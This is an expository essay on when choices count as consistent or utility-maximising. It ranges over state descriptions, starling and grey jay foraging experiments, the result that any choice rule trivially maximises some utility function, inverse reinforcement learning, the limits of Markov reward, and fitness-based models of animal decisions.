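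People ignore most of these differences in practice. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, Ngo would take this as evidence of incoherent preferences, even though only someone who accepts the second offer has an ice cream and a memory of refusing one. But an agent can satisfy the axioms while caring enormously about that memory, or about the exact pattern of static on a television. To say anything definite about behaviour, we have to group outcomes by the features that people consider important, and the usual arguments for coherence don't specify how. Ngo preferred to stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and instead describe how "goal-directed" an agent is, which is openly a matter of judgement.

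Ngo later noted that he was no longer confident that his two definitions were useful, though he stood by the broad argument. The point about recurrence doesn't depend on either definition. If s(t) and s(t′) are complete descriptions of two different occasions, they are never equal, so state-consistency holds automatically. But coarser descriptions need not all be equally arbitrary. Most people would share Ngo's view of the ice cream, and most would change their minds if the price had halved between the two offers. We need a principle that explains why the price belongs in the state and the television static doesn't.

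### Enough to predict what happens next

The mathematics of sequential decisions offers one such principle. A description of states has the *Markov property* if, once we know the present state and choice, the earlier history adds nothing to our prediction of the next state:

P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, xₜ) = P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, xₜ, sₜ₋₁, xₜ₋₁, …).

Suppose the nuts are salty, and the animal becomes thirsty after two meals of nuts in a row but not after one. The label "hungry" lacks the Markov property, because the effect of eating nuts also depends on the previous meal. An animal that alternates nuts and melon to avoid thirst looks inconsistent if the keeper records only "hungry". If the keeper also records the amount of salt in its body, the state is enough to predict the effect of eating nuts, and the animal's choices no longer look inconsistent.

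The Markov property can show that a description leaves out too much, but not that it includes too much. The complete history always has the property, because nothing is left to add. Choosing the coarsest description that has the property doesn't work either, because that description has only one state. It has the property because the next state is always the same as the current one. We first have to decide what matters enough for the state to predict, such as thirst, food or danger.

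A state that includes everything needed to predict the future may still leave out something that matters to an agent that cares about the past. When Ngo's musician is about to play the final note, whether he has played the rest of the song doesn't change how that note will sound, but it greatly affects whether playing it gives him what he wants.

Memory causes a related difficulty. In a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of choice with incomplete information, the state usually leaves out what the agent remembers. Ngo thinks that arguments about coherence have to put it back in. Otherwise, someone who leaves a good place for a bad one in order to learn something, and then returns, would count as incoherent. This seems right, although it brings back the danger that no state will ever recur, since a memory that is never lost makes each occasion different from the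 last. (Agents that forget have a different problem, because they may be unable to tell two situations apart.)

### Beliefs, needs and training

Perhaps the state should contain only what the agent believes and what it needs. This definition accounts for the evening diner, whose needs changed, and for Luce and Raiffa's customer, who changed his opinion of the kitchen, while excluding the television static.

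An animal's state includes its beliefs, and the options on offer can change those beliefs. Schuck-Paim and Kacelnik, in *Rationality in risk-sensitive foraging choices by starlings*, warn experimenters to judge a choice by what the animal knows, because it may not know everything the experimenter knows. They draw on work by the biologist Alasdair Houston, who showed that adding a poor option can change which option is best if the animal treats today's menu as a sign of what it will find later. For example, if melon appears only when the keeper is running out of nuts, an animal that sees melon has a reason to eat more nuts now.

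But beliefs and present needs don't seem enough to explain starlings' choices. Pompilio and Kacelnik, in *State-dependent learning and suboptimal choice*, describe birds that learned to get identical food from two sources, one when hungrier and the other when less hungry. In later tests, the birds preferred the source they had used when hungrier, however hungry they were at the time. So two equally hungry birds may choose differently from the same options because they were hungry on different days in the past.

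*Context-Dependent Preferences in Starlings* reports that the birds' choices depended partly on which options they had learned about together. In training, A was paired with B, and C with D. Food came 5 seconds after a bird chose A, 10 seconds after it chose B or C, and later still after it chose D. B was therefore the slower option in its pair, and C the faster. When seven birds later chose between B and C, they chose C 69.7 per cent of the time on average, even though the delays were equal. The length of the delay also mattered, since they chose C only 19.8 per cent of the time when the alternative was A.

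We can account for these results by including the bird's training in the state, specifically which options it met together and how hungry it was at the time. An experimenter can record this before the test, and it stays fixed while the bird makes hundreds of choices. Including the value the bird has learned to attach to each option would also work, but it is less informative because it comes close to including the preference itself, and "the bird chooses C whenever it is in a state of preferring C" tells us almost nothing.

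### Influences that ought not to matter

Some things affect choice without changing what the agent needs or what it believes about the options. Yuval Salant and Ariel Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, represent a choice problem as a menu A together with a *frame* f. A frame is observable information that affects the choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options, such as their order in a list. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, similarly pair the menu with an *ancillary condition*, a feature of the situation that may affect what a person chooses but that someone choosing on the person's behalf should ignore. Their examples include how information is presented and the labelling of one option as the status quo.

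A rule that gives a choice for each menu and frame has the same form as c(menu, state). Suppose an animal always eats from the leftmost bowl. It is state-consistent if the state includes the arrangement of the bowls, and inconsistent otherwise, because its choice between nuts and melon depends on where the keeper put them. We can leave the arrangement out of the state only if we think a bowl's position is no reason to prefer what is in it. As with Broome's rule for telling outcomes apart, we need some idea of what counts as a good reason before we can test for consistency.

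Bernheim and Rangel show that an observer can rank options without deciding which conditions matter. They rank x above y if the agent never chooses y when x is available, under any ancillary condition. This ranking can't contain a cycle, because an agent offered all the options in the cycle together would have to reject every one, but it has to choose something. However, the ranking may leave many pairs of options unranked. For the animal that eats from the left, it ranks no food above another, because every food is sometimes on the left. Bernheim and Rangel allow an observer to set aside choices that a person made while misunderstanding the options, which makes the ranking more informative but requires evidence from outside the choices.

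### Identifying the state without looking at the choice

Whichever features the state includes, the observer has to be able to identify the agent's state without using the choice it is supposed to explain. If the keeper infers from the animal taking melon that it was thirsty, then "it takes melon when thirsty" can never turn out false. Inventing a norm after each choice to excuse it has the same fault.

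For animals, there are many independent signs of state. Schuck-Paim (2003), in *The Starling as a Rational Decision-Maker*, mentions energy reserves, body temperature and gut contents. An experimenter can also produce the state directly, by feeding some birds more than others. Other choices can also serve as evidence: if the animal drank a lot of water at eleven, the keeper may predict that it will leave the melon at noon. But the keeper must not wait for the noon choice and then decide how thirsty the animal was.

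This makes a proposed description of the state testable, provided that its features recur. The state can include the time of day, for instance, but not the date. It doesn't produce one correct description, because someone still has to propose the features that matter. In the ice cream example, an observer might list appetite, money, price and what the person knows about the shop. If none of these changed between the two offers, the person was inconsistent under that description. Someone who thinks the memory of refusing made the difference can add it to the list, but should then expect the person to refuse first and accept second on other days as well.

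### Hunger and the starlings

Schuck-Paim and colleagues tested one such proposal with 28 wild-caught starlings. Unlike people, who can be told about their options, animals usually learn about them by experience. The researchers suspected that adding an inferior option to an experiment changed how much the animals ate, and that the resulting change in hunger affected their choices.

The birds pecked coloured keys to get crushed food pellets. The two main options, here called "large" and "quick", gave the same amount of food per second of waiting. The two inferior options, or *decoys*, each gave half as much per second. These rates leave out the 60-second pause after every feed, and including it changes the comparison considerably.

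| Option | Units of food | Wait | Units per second of waiting | Units per minute, including the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 5 | 10 s | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Quick | 2 | 4 s | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Slow decoy | 5 | 20 s | 0.25 | 3.8 |
| Small decoy | 1 | 4 s | 0.25 | 0.9 |

The slow decoy feeds a bird four times as fast as the small decoy. A bird that trains with the slow decoy will therefore have eaten more before its later choices, even when the decoy is no longer offered.

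In the next experiment, ten starlings chose between a large option and a quick one, without any decoy. The researchers gave them as much extra food as they would have got from one decoy or the other on a quarter of their feeding opportunities. The birds preferred the large option more strongly when they got less extra food (F = 12.1, p < 0.008), so a difference in intake was enough to change their choices.

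The remaining twelve birds formed two groups of six, and each bird trained with each decoy in turn. In one group, the researchers let the decoys affect intake naturally. These birds tended to prefer large over quick more strongly after training with the small decoy (p = 0.06). In the other group, the researchers gave extra food to equalize total intake and found no difference (p = 0.677).

The first group also appeared to violate regularity, since adding an option seemed to make an existing one more popular. The birds chose the quick option more often from three options including the slow decoy than they did from the two main options after training with the small decoy (p = 0.049). But this comparison is between better-fed and hungrier birds. The researchers had also mixed menus of two and three options at random within each treatment, so that average hunger would be the same for both. They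 found no significant violation when they compared these menus, and none in either comparison for the group with equal intake.

The time the birds took to start pecking gave evidence of their condition separate from their choices. When intake was allowed to differ, the better-fed birds took longer to start, even when only one key was lit (p = 0.003). When intake was equalised, the difference was not significant (p = 0.13). The preference for the large option also grew faster during sessions with the lower intake, as expected if a food shortage was building up.

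With only six birds, a real effect can easily go undetected, so the absence of violations in the group with equal intake is weak evidence on its own. Only one of the two predicted violations of regularity was significant, and only barely. The experiment without decoys is more convincing because it changed only the birds' intake. An earlier experiment in Schuck-Paim's thesis, with a different design and twelve birds, found the same preference for the large option among birds that had trained with the small decoy (p < 0.01).

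Theories of decoys in human choice also predict the opposite effect, because they hold that an option looks better next to something clearly worse. The slow decoy offered the same amount as the large option after twice the wait, so it should have made the large option more attractive, but the birds' preference for the large option was weaker. The theory that a new option takes choices mainly from whatever it resembles does predict a weaker preference, but it doesn't easily explain why the effect appeared when no decoy was on the menu, or why the effect disappeared when the birds ate the same amount.

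Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest that a hungry bird loses more by taking the poorer option. If extra food does less good to a bird that already has plenty, a well-fed bird loses less by choosing a quick reward over a large one, so it can do so more often. It may also be less attentive.

Even with intake under control, the starlings were not state-consistent. From the same menu, they took the large option on some trials and the quick option on others. Schuck-Paim and colleagues think that trying the poorer option now and then may help an animal notice changes. The experiments support a weaker claim, that the same state and menu give the same *probabilities* of choice.

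Other tests on starlings gave mostly similar results. In *Starlings uphold principles of economic rationality for delay and probability of reward*, Monteiro, Vasconcelos and Kacelnik trained birds with five options that differed in delay, or six that differed in the probability of food, and then offered them pairs and triples. The birds showed strong stochastic transitivity: if they chose a over b at least half the time, and b over c at least half the time, they chose a over c at least as often as they made either of those choices. Adding a third option didn't change their relative preferences. Bateson (2002) also found no violation of transitivity or regularity in starlings, but a third option did strengthen their preference for their favourite over their second favourite. She took this as a sign that starlings value options by comparing them with each other.

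### The grey jays

Grey jays survive the winter on food they have hidden, so the size of the hoard is part of their state. Thomas Waite gave one group of jays 25 choices between one raisin and three, with both options half a metre inside a tube. A second group chose 25 times between two single raisins at the same depth. Both groups then chose between one raisin 30 centimetres inside a tube and three raisins 70 centimetres inside, where a bird would presumably feel less safe. The jays that had previously been offered only single raisins were more willing to go deeper for three.

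Waite took this to show that earlier options distort how a jay values later ones. Schuck-Paim and colleagues pointed out that the first group had collected about 62 raisins by then, and the second only 25. If each extra raisin matters less as the hoard grows, the second group had more to gain from taking the risk. Schuck-Paim and colleagues gave a similar explanation for an experiment in which hummingbirds changed their preference between two kinds of flower when a third was available. The third kind supplied energy more slowly, so birds that visited it would probably have been hungrier. They were only suggesting an explanation for old data, though, and said that someone would have to check how often the birds fed.

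Waite later took state seriously. Nevai, Waite and Passino (2007), in *State-dependent choice and ecological rationality*, discuss an experiment in which jays received 250 extra raisins before choosing between one raisin 5 centimetres inside a tunnel and three raisins 45 centimetres inside. By Schuck-Paim and colleagues' reasoning, the jays should have become more cautious. On average they became less cautious, although the change wasn't significant for any single bird.

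To explain this, Nevai and colleagues assume that a very small hoard does little for a jay's chances of surviving the winter and breeding, that a middling hoard gains a lot from each addition, and that a very large one gains little. They write the value of a hoard of x items as

V(x) = xᵐ / (xᵐ + cᵐ),

which is an S-shaped curve that reaches one half at x = c. The advantage of the riskier option is

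θ(x) = 2V′(x) − 0.0016V(x).

The first term is the benefit of two more raisins, and the second is the extra risk of being killed multiplied by what the jay would lose. The jay chooses the riskier option with probability 1/(1 + exp(1.73 − 756θ)), where the constant 1.73 is a bias towards safety.

With m = 4.5 and c = 1,000, which Nevai and colleagues use for a typical case, a jay with 600 items takes the risk about 29 per cent of the time. Adding 250 items raises this to 41 per cent. But if the jay starts with 1,000 items, adding 250 lowers the figure from 35 per cent to 18 per cent. The model can therefore explain why a jay becomes bolder or more cautious, depending on the size of its initial hoard.

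Jays hide tens of thousands of food items, which would put them far beyond the point where extra food makes them bolder. Nevai and colleagues suggest that the birds act as though they had only about a thousand, roughly what they hide in a day or so. They reason, sensibly, that other animals steal hidden food and that much of it rots in a warm autumn. But they arrived at the figure partly by working out what size of hoard would fit the birds' choices, so those choices can't confirm it. They acknowledge that a decisive test would need much larger changes in the hoard, which could be made, for example, by keeping some jays in captivity for a while. The starling experiments are better evidence for the effect of state because the researchers controlled what the birds ate.

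### What a hidden state cannot explain

An unnoticed state can push choices in either direction, but it can't explain every apparent inconsistency if the experimenter assigns the menus at random. Suppose an animal follows an order of preference in each state, and its state varies in ways the experimenter doesn't see. With random assignment, the animal is no more likely to be hungry when offered one menu than when offered another.

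Under these conditions, the animal's choices satisfy alpha in every state, so adding options to a menu can't make it choose any of the original options more often on average. The animal can violate regularity only if seeing the menu changes the state, as it did for the customer who read about frog's legs.

A hidden state can produce a cycle, but only a weak one. If three states are equally common, with the orders nuts > grain > melon, grain > melon > nuts, and melon > nuts > grain, the keeper will find that the animal takes nuts over grain, grain over melon, and melon over nuts, each two thirds of the time. A single order can agree with at most two of these three preferences, so the three proportions cannot add up to more than 2 for any mixture of orders. For the keeper's second animal, which makes the same three choices every time, they add up to 3. So if the keeper had drawn the menus at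 random, unnoticed changes between hungry, cold and thirsty could not explain that animal's cycle.

A hidden state can also explain the change in relative preference that Bateson found. Suppose a bird ranks the options x > y > z on 60 per cent of occasions, y > x > z on 20 per cent, and z > y > x on the remaining 20 per cent. With only x and y available, it takes x 60 per cent of the time. When z is added, it takes x 60 per cent of the time and y 20 per cent, so x's share of the choices that go to x or y rises from 60 to 75 per cent. Bateson's explanation may still be right, but her result alone can't rule out a changing state.

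Schuck-Paim and colleagues don't claim that state explains every reported violation. They leave aside Waite's report of intransitive choices in grey jays, and a 2002 study by Sharoni Shafir, Waite and Brian Smith in which the preferences of honeybees and grey jays depended on the other options available. An experimenter would have to equalise what the animals eat and mix the menus at random to find out whether such cases are real exceptions. They would be if regularity still failed, or if the choice proportions around a cycle still added up to more than 2.

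## Can every rule from states to choices be described as maximising something?

We can describe even the keeper's second animal, which takes nuts over grain, grain over melon and melon over nuts, as maximising something. Take any choice rule c and let

u(x, m, s) = 1 if x = c(m, s), and 0 otherwise,

where x is an option, m is the menu and s is the state. On every menu, in every state, one option scores 1 and the rest score 0, and the agent takes the one that scores 1. For the second animal, nuts score 1 against grain and 0 against melon.

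The function above fits this animal's choices because its number for nuts changes with the menu. An order of preference would give each food one fixed number, so no order fits these choices.

The proof needs only a choice rule, so it works for every state-consistent agent. Conversely, if an agent always takes the highest-scoring option under some function of the option, the menu and the state, and there are never ties, then it chooses the same option whenever the menu and state are the same. Saying that an agent maximises such a function therefore means only that it is state-consistent. If we allow ties, the claim is even weaker, because every agent, however erratic, maximises a function that scores every option 0.

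### Whole histories

The same construction works for agents whose choices depend on their whole past. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Shah supposes that we know what an agent would do after every possible history h, and sets U(h, x) = 1 if it would take x after h, and 0 otherwise. Over 100 steps, an agent that always follows its own policy gets a total utility of 100, while one that departs from it once gets 99.

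This needs a small change if the agent's choices affect how long it runs. Suppose a robot's policy is to switch itself off at the tenth step, which gives it a total of 10 points. If it stayed on at that step and then followed its policy for another 90 steps, it would collect 99, so the policy wouldn't maximise U. We can fix this by giving no points after the first departure from the policy, so that staying on yields only the 9 points from the earlier steps.

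An older version avoids the problem by scoring each history as a whole. *Learning what to value* (Dewey, 2011) discusses "observation-utility maximisers", agents that assign a utility to every possible history of their actions and observations and act to maximise expected utility. Dewey pointed out in an early draft that every agent is one, because we can assign 1 to histories in which each action is the one the agent would have taken, and 0 to all others.

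Yudkowsky claimed that strong optimisation removes any incoherence we could notice. Shah replied that this doesn't make every very capable AI system dangerous, because the danger comes from systems that pursue goals, and a system can maximise expected utility without pursuing goals. He also explained why the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern doesn't show that such a system pursues goals. Most of its axioms are about gambles, but there are no gambles if we know the whole policy and the world is deterministic. The remaining requirement is that preferences be transitive, and we can satisfy it by ranking the history the agent brings about above all the others.

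### The machine that goes in circles

In an online argument about whether every agent has a utility function, one participant proposed a three-state machine as a counterexample. The machine goes from A to B, B to C, and C back to A. Its current state determines what it does next, so it is state-consistent.

Suppose the machine could also stay where it is, and that moving doesn't itself add to or subtract from what it collects. Give A, B and C the values 0, 1 and 2, and let the machine collect the value of the state it is in after each step. Going round collects 3 every three steps, while staying in C collects 6. For any values that aren't all equal, a machine in the best state does better by staying there, because it collects the highest value at every step, while going round sometimes collects less. Giving later steps less weight doesn't change this. If all three values are equal, going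 round is optimal, but so is everything else the machine could do.

So no values placed on the states alone can explain why the machine moves, just as no values placed on cities could explain Ngo's traveller. It matters that the machine can stay put. If it had to move, and each state led only to the next one round the circle, any values would fit because it would have no alternative.

Another participant answered with a utility function that depends on where the machine is now:

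| Current state | Value of A next | Value of B next | Value of C next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A machine that always moves to the state with the highest value in its current row of the table will cycle forever. But the table is just the machine's rule written in ones and zeros.

An animal that walks from its food to its water to its nest and back to its food makes the same loop, and the value of going to the water also changes along the way. Here we can attribute the change to the animal having eaten and become thirsty, and we can check how thirsty it is without waiting to see where it goes.

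### Does the function explain anything?

The participants disagreed about whether the machine really has a utility function. One side said that it does, as does any agent a computer could simulate. To build a maximiser that behaves like the agent, we simulate the agent to find out what it would do, give that action a utility of 1 and every other action 0, and then take the action with the highest utility. This meets the definition of a utility maximiser, and defenders counted it as an advantage that the theory covers every case.

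The other side compared this to the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. The simulated agent chooses its action before anything is assigned a utility. The device would behave the same way without the step that assigns utilities, so the utilities can't help explain its behaviour.

Sen had made a similar complaint about economics in *Rational Fools* (1977). If choosing x over y is enough to show that you prefer x, and your utility is only a number that represents such preferences, you can hardly avoid maximising your own utility, whether you are an altruist or an egoist. Sen makes an exception for people whose choices are inconsistent, meaning that they fit no order of preference. But if utility can depend on the menu, as it does for the keeper's second animal, even some of these people count as maximising it.

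The function made of ones and zeros exists, and someone who knows the whole rule can calculate it before the agent acts, so it isn't always an after-the-fact description. But it predicts only what the rule already predicts, which matters because we usually know only part of the rule. Suppose the keeper has seen a hungry animal choose nuts when offered all three foods, and grain over melon. If the animal has an order of preference, it must be nuts, then grain, then melon, so the keeper can predict that it will take nuts over grain and nuts over melon. The function has blanks for those two menus, and the keeper can fill them only by watching the animal choose. So the critics have the better case about why an agent does what it does, or what it will do next.

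### How to make the claim say something

One way to give the claim content is to restrict in advance what utility may depend on. The claim that the machine maximises a value placed on its states rules out most of what the machine might do, and is false, whereas anything the machine might do is compatible with its maximising a value placed on pairs of states. The restriction also needs a reason. For example, we might let utility depend only on an animal's reserves of energy and water because those affect whether it survives.

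In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace accepts that even a creature that just twitches maximises some utility function, but argues that considerations of coherence can still affect which behaviour we are likely to see. Other critics of Shah point out that developers often train AI systems by grading the results, and that such training would weed out a system that wasted effort going in circles. This is a good reason to expect such a system's utility function to depend on results, but it relies on a fact about training that can't be derived from the theorem alone. It is compatible with Shah's argument, since he objected only to inferring goals from coherence or intelligence alone.

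The other way is to require the utility function to be simpler than the rule it explains. With ten foods, an order of preference takes ten numbers, and those settle the choice from all 1,013 menus of two or more foods. The function made of ones and zeros needs a separate entry for every menu, so it is no simpler than the rule. The difference is even greater with gambles. There are infinitely many gambles over ten outcomes, but if the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern hold, ten utilities settle the choice between any two of them.

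We have to compare the function with the shortest statement of the rule, because some rules are simple without maximising anything interesting. Sen's guest, for example, chooses the second largest slice of cake on the plate. We could give that slice a score of 1 and the others 0, but this only restates her rule.

Simplicity also isn't enough on its own. The simplest function gives every option the same value, so it fits any behaviour. We also have to assume that the agent is trying to make its utility high. Always taking the option with the highest u leads to the same choices as always taking the option with the lowest −u, and the two functions are about equally simple, so we can't tell from the choices which the agent is doing.

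### Rewards that make a policy optimal

Computer scientists have worked out much of this precisely for *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns how to behave from a numerical signal called *reward*. Their standard model is the *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states, a set of options in each state (usually called actions), and a probability P(s′ | s, x) that the next state will be s′ if the agent takes x in s. At each step the agent receives a reward R, which can depend only on the current state, the option taken and the next state. Because the state determines which options are available, a policy π can be a function that assigns an option π(s) to each state s.

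The value of a policy from state s is the expected total of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

V(s) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …].

Here R₀ is the reward for the first step, R₁ for the next, and so on. The discount factor γ is usually between 0 and 1. If it is 0.9, a reward of 10 that comes one step later is worth 9. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any state.

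If the reward may depend on the option, the easy proof still works. Let R(s, x) = 1 when x = π(s), and 0 otherwise. Following π earns 1 at every step, and no policy can earn more, so π is optimal. The table for the three-state machine is a reward of this kind.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), asked what happens when the reward depends on the state alone. They wanted to work backwards from an agent's policy to the rewards it might be maximising. In that case the agent gets R(s) now whatever it does, so its choice matters only through where it goes next. A policy π is optimal exactly when, for every state s and every option x,

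E[V(s′) | s, π(s)] ≥ E[V(s′) | s, x],

where V is the value of continuing with π. For a finite number of states, these conditions become a set of linear inequalities in the rewards, so a computer can search for solutions efficiently.

For the three-state machine, the condition requires moving on to be at least as good as staying. So V(B) ≥ V(A), V(C) ≥ V(B) and V(A) ≥ V(C), which means all three values are equal. Since V(s) = R(s) + γV(s′), the three rewards must be equal too. The machine's policy is therefore optimal only if the rewards are constant, and in that case every other policy is also optimal.

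Ng and Russell's inequalities always have at least one solution, because a reward of 0 everywhere satisfies them, and they often have many others. Ng and Russell therefore preferred rewards that make the agent's option in each state better than the next best one by a large margin. They also suggested penalising large rewards, to favour simple solutions with rewards in only a few states. These are sensible ways to choose among the solutions, but the researcher has to add them, because they don't follow from the observed policy.

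### What no reward can express

Researchers in reinforcement learning often assume Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising expected total reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested this idea by asking whether a designer could always find a reward for a given task. A task could be specified as a set of acceptable policies, a possibly incomplete ranking of policies, or a similar ranking of the sequences of states and options that might result. For each of these three types, they found tasks that no reward of the kind defined above can express.

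One of their examples has two states and two options, and the acceptable policies are those that take a different option in each state. Suppose a keeper offers an animal nuts and melon every morning and every evening, and wants it to eat one food in the morning and the other in the evening, in either order. The state is just the time of day.

Let f be the value of what the animal eats in the morning and g the value, suitably discounted, of what it eats in the evening. Both acceptable diets must have the highest possible value, M:

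f(nuts) + g(melon) = M and f(melon) + g(nuts) = M.

Adding these and rearranging gives

[f(nuts) + g(nuts)] + [f(melon) + g(melon)] = 2M.

Neither nuts twice nor melon twice can be worth more than M, so each must be worth exactly M. Any reward that makes both varied diets optimal therefore also makes both monotonous ones optimal.

Abel and colleagues also allowed a looser standard, in which the acceptable policies can differ in value as long as they all beat the unacceptable ones. This helps if the keeper wants the animal to eat nuts at least once a day. We can reward nuts more than melon at both meals, which gives melon twice the lowest value, though it also ranks nuts twice above nuts once. But the looser standard doesn't help with the varied diet. Nuts then melon beats nuts twice only if melon is worth more than nuts in the evening, and melon then nuts beats nuts twice only if melon is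 worth more in the morning. If both are true, melon twice has the highest value.

The keeper can solve the problem by including what the animal ate that morning in the evening state. A reward of 1 for eating the other food then expresses the task. So whether a reward can express a task depends on what the state includes, as does whether an agent is consistent.

Such tasks aren't rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three options, and tested 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. Failures became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike, although this trend may depend on the environments they used. Their test compares each acceptable policy with those that differ from it by a single choice, and looks for a reward that puts all the acceptable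 policies ahead by some margin. It runs in polynomial time, so the computation doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and it correctly reports when no suitable reward exists. They also showed that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) describes exactly which sets of policies a reward can make optimal. Each state must have its own set of permissible options, and a policy must be optimal if and only if it always picks from the set for its current state. An earlier example from Abel and colleagues, the task "always go in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position, does not meet this condition. All four directions would have to be permissible everywhere, so an agent that zigzags would also be optimal. The result also implies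 that no reward can make a random mixture of options the only optimal policy.

The easy proof still holds because a policy that always takes one particular option in each state corresponds to permissible sets with one member each, so some reward makes it the only optimal policy. There may be no suitable reward when a task accepts several policies but not the mixtures of their choices, or when it ranks policies that the agent doesn't follow.

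In an apparent exception from Abel and colleagues' paper, the task requires a particular choice in a state that the agent never reaches, so that choice can't affect the value of a policy from the starting state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses this case in a framework where preferring one policy to another means eventually preferring the distribution of outcomes it produces. If two policies produce the same distribution, neither can be preferred in that sense, so there is no preference for a reward to express. This seems a reasonable reply if we care only about what happens, but it is less convincing if we also care what the agent would have done in the unreached state.

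Another way to study what rewards can express is to start with preferences and ask which of them lead to rewards. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, began with the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, applied to gambles over whole histories. These alone allow a separate utility for every history. They then added *memorylessness*, which requires that a preference between two futures starting from the same state not depend on what came before. Utility must then have the form

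u(t, τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ),

where t is one step from state to state, τ is everything after it, r(t) is a reward and m(t) is a positive multiplier. Two numbers for each possible step now replace one number for each history. A stronger axiom yields the ordinary sum of rewards, and a stronger one still makes utility depend only on where the agent starts and finishes. Ngo's musician violates memorylessness if his state includes only the note he is about to play.

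*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives an example of preferences that look sensible but don't fit any reward with a fixed discount factor. An agent walks for ever along a cliff with three parallel paths, and can jump down to the next path but can't climb back up. The example assigns utilities to seven plans, including staying on each path and jumping down at various times. Staying on the low path has a utility of 100, which is higher than staying on the middle one. But the utilities of the other five plans determine the rewards, and in the worked example those rewards give the low path a value of −30 and the middle path −20. Any fixed discount factor puts these two paths in the wrong order.

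The paper argues that the fixed discount factor is at fault, because the utilities satisfy the paper's seven axioms for rational planning. Those axioms allow the discount factor to vary with the state and the option taken, and even to exceed 1 for a while, as long as the distant future eventually counts for less. The paper also proves that some reward with a fixed discount factor gives the agent's best policy its true utility from every state. That reward can still assign the wrong utilities to other policies, so it may reproduce everything the agent does while misstating how much worse the alternatives would have been.

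## When do choices made in different states serve a single quantity?

In the first table, utilities of 3, 2 and 1 for nuts, grain and melon fit the animal's choices when it is hungry, and 1, 2 and 3 fit them when it is thirsty. But 100, 200 and 300 would fit the thirsty choices equally well, and so would 1,001, 1,002 and 1,003. We therefore can't tell from the order of preference within each state whether getting the right food matters more to the animal when it is hungry or when it is thirsty, or which state it would rather be in.

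To find out, the keeper needs choices that reach across states. Suppose the animal can press one of two levers in the evening, before it knows whether it will wake up hungry or thirsty. One lever brings nuts in the morning and the other brings melon. If the animal wakes up hungry with probability p and thirsty otherwise, and uₕ and uₜ are its utilities in the two states, the nuts lever is better when

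p[uₕ(nuts) − uₕ(melon)] > (1 − p)[uₜ(melon) − uₜ(nuts)].

With p = 1/2 and the first set of utilities, both sides equal 1, so the levers are equally good. If the thirsty utilities are 100, 200 and 300, the right side rises to 100 and the animal should press the melon lever. Both sets of utilities fit every choice in the table, but they imply different preferences between the levers.

The keeper can't tell the first set from 1,001, 1,002 and 1,003 by watching which levers the animal presses, because a thirsty morning brings the extra 1,000 whichever lever it chooses. To tell them apart, the keeper needs a choice that affects which state comes next. Suppose the animal can sleep in a cold box and wake up hungry, or in a hot box and wake up thirsty, and its favourite food for that condition is waiting either way. The boxes are equally good under the first set, at 3 each, but under the other set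 the hot box is worth 1,003 and the cold box is still worth 3.

### Fitness as a common measure

Biologists often compare states using evolution rather than extra choices. Schuck-Paim and colleagues explain that models of feeding treat an option's value as depending on both its properties and the chooser's state, which is clear in a model but hard to test.

McNamara, Houston and Collins, in *Optimality Models in Behavioural Biology*, show how to do the calculation. In the simplest case, fitness is the expected number of surviving offspring an animal produces over its life. Its *reproductive value* V(s, t) is the number it can still expect from time t onwards if it is in state s. A dead animal's reproductive value is 0. For a living one,

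V(s, t) = max { B(s, t, x) + E[V(s′, t + 1)] },

where the maximum is over the available actions x, B is the expected number of offspring that the animal produces in this step and that survive it, and s′ is the state it reaches next. Outside the breeding season B is 0, so V(s, t) is just the highest expected value of V(s′, t + 1). We start at the end, where we know what each state is worth, and work backwards one step at a time.

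McNamara and colleagues apply this to a vole that can stay under cover or come out for food and risk meeting a predator. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vole uses one unit of energy an hour and gains two by going out. A predator kills it with probability 0.1 if it goes out in the second-last hour of daylight, and 0.2 if it goes out in the last. If it reaches dusk with at least 3 units, it survives the night and can expect 10 offspring. With fewer, it starves.

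| Energy reserves | Second-last hour | Last hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | go out (7.2) | nothing helps (0) |
| 2 | go out (7.2) | go out (8) |
| 3 | go out (9) | go out (8) |
| 4 | go out (9) | stay (10) |
| 5 or more | stay (10) | stay (10) |

The figures in brackets are reproductive values. In the last hour, a vole with 3 units that stays in will have only 2 at dusk, so it should go out, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. A vole with 4 units can safely stay in. An hour earlier, a vole with 4 units that stays in will start the last hour with 3, which is worth 8. If it goes out and survives, it will have 5, so going out is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and is the better choice.

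A vole with 4 units therefore feeds in one hour and hides in the next. Both choices serve the same quantity, but the vole would look inconsistent to someone who left the hour out of its state.

In general, if z is the risk of death and e the energy in the food, the vole should go out when

V(s + e − 1, t + 1) − V(s − 1, t + 1) > zV(s + e − 1, t + 1).

The left side is what the food is worth, and the right side is the risk of death multiplied by what the vole would lose by dying. (The earlier model of grey jays and their hidden raisins has the same two quantities.) Both sides are measured in offspring, so we can compare gains in different states. In the last hour, the same food is worth 10 offspring to a vole with 3 units and nothing to a vole with 4.

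Real animals may not maximise this quantity. McNamara and colleagues point out that in some genetic systems natural selection lowers a population's average fitness. Selection also tends to produce simple rules that work well enough in the usual surroundings. For instance, many birds prefer to sit on the largest egg, and will try to incubate objects far too large to be eggs if an experimenter supplies them. Counting offspring is also a simplification, since some offspring are in better condition than others, and those born earlier may start breeding earlier.

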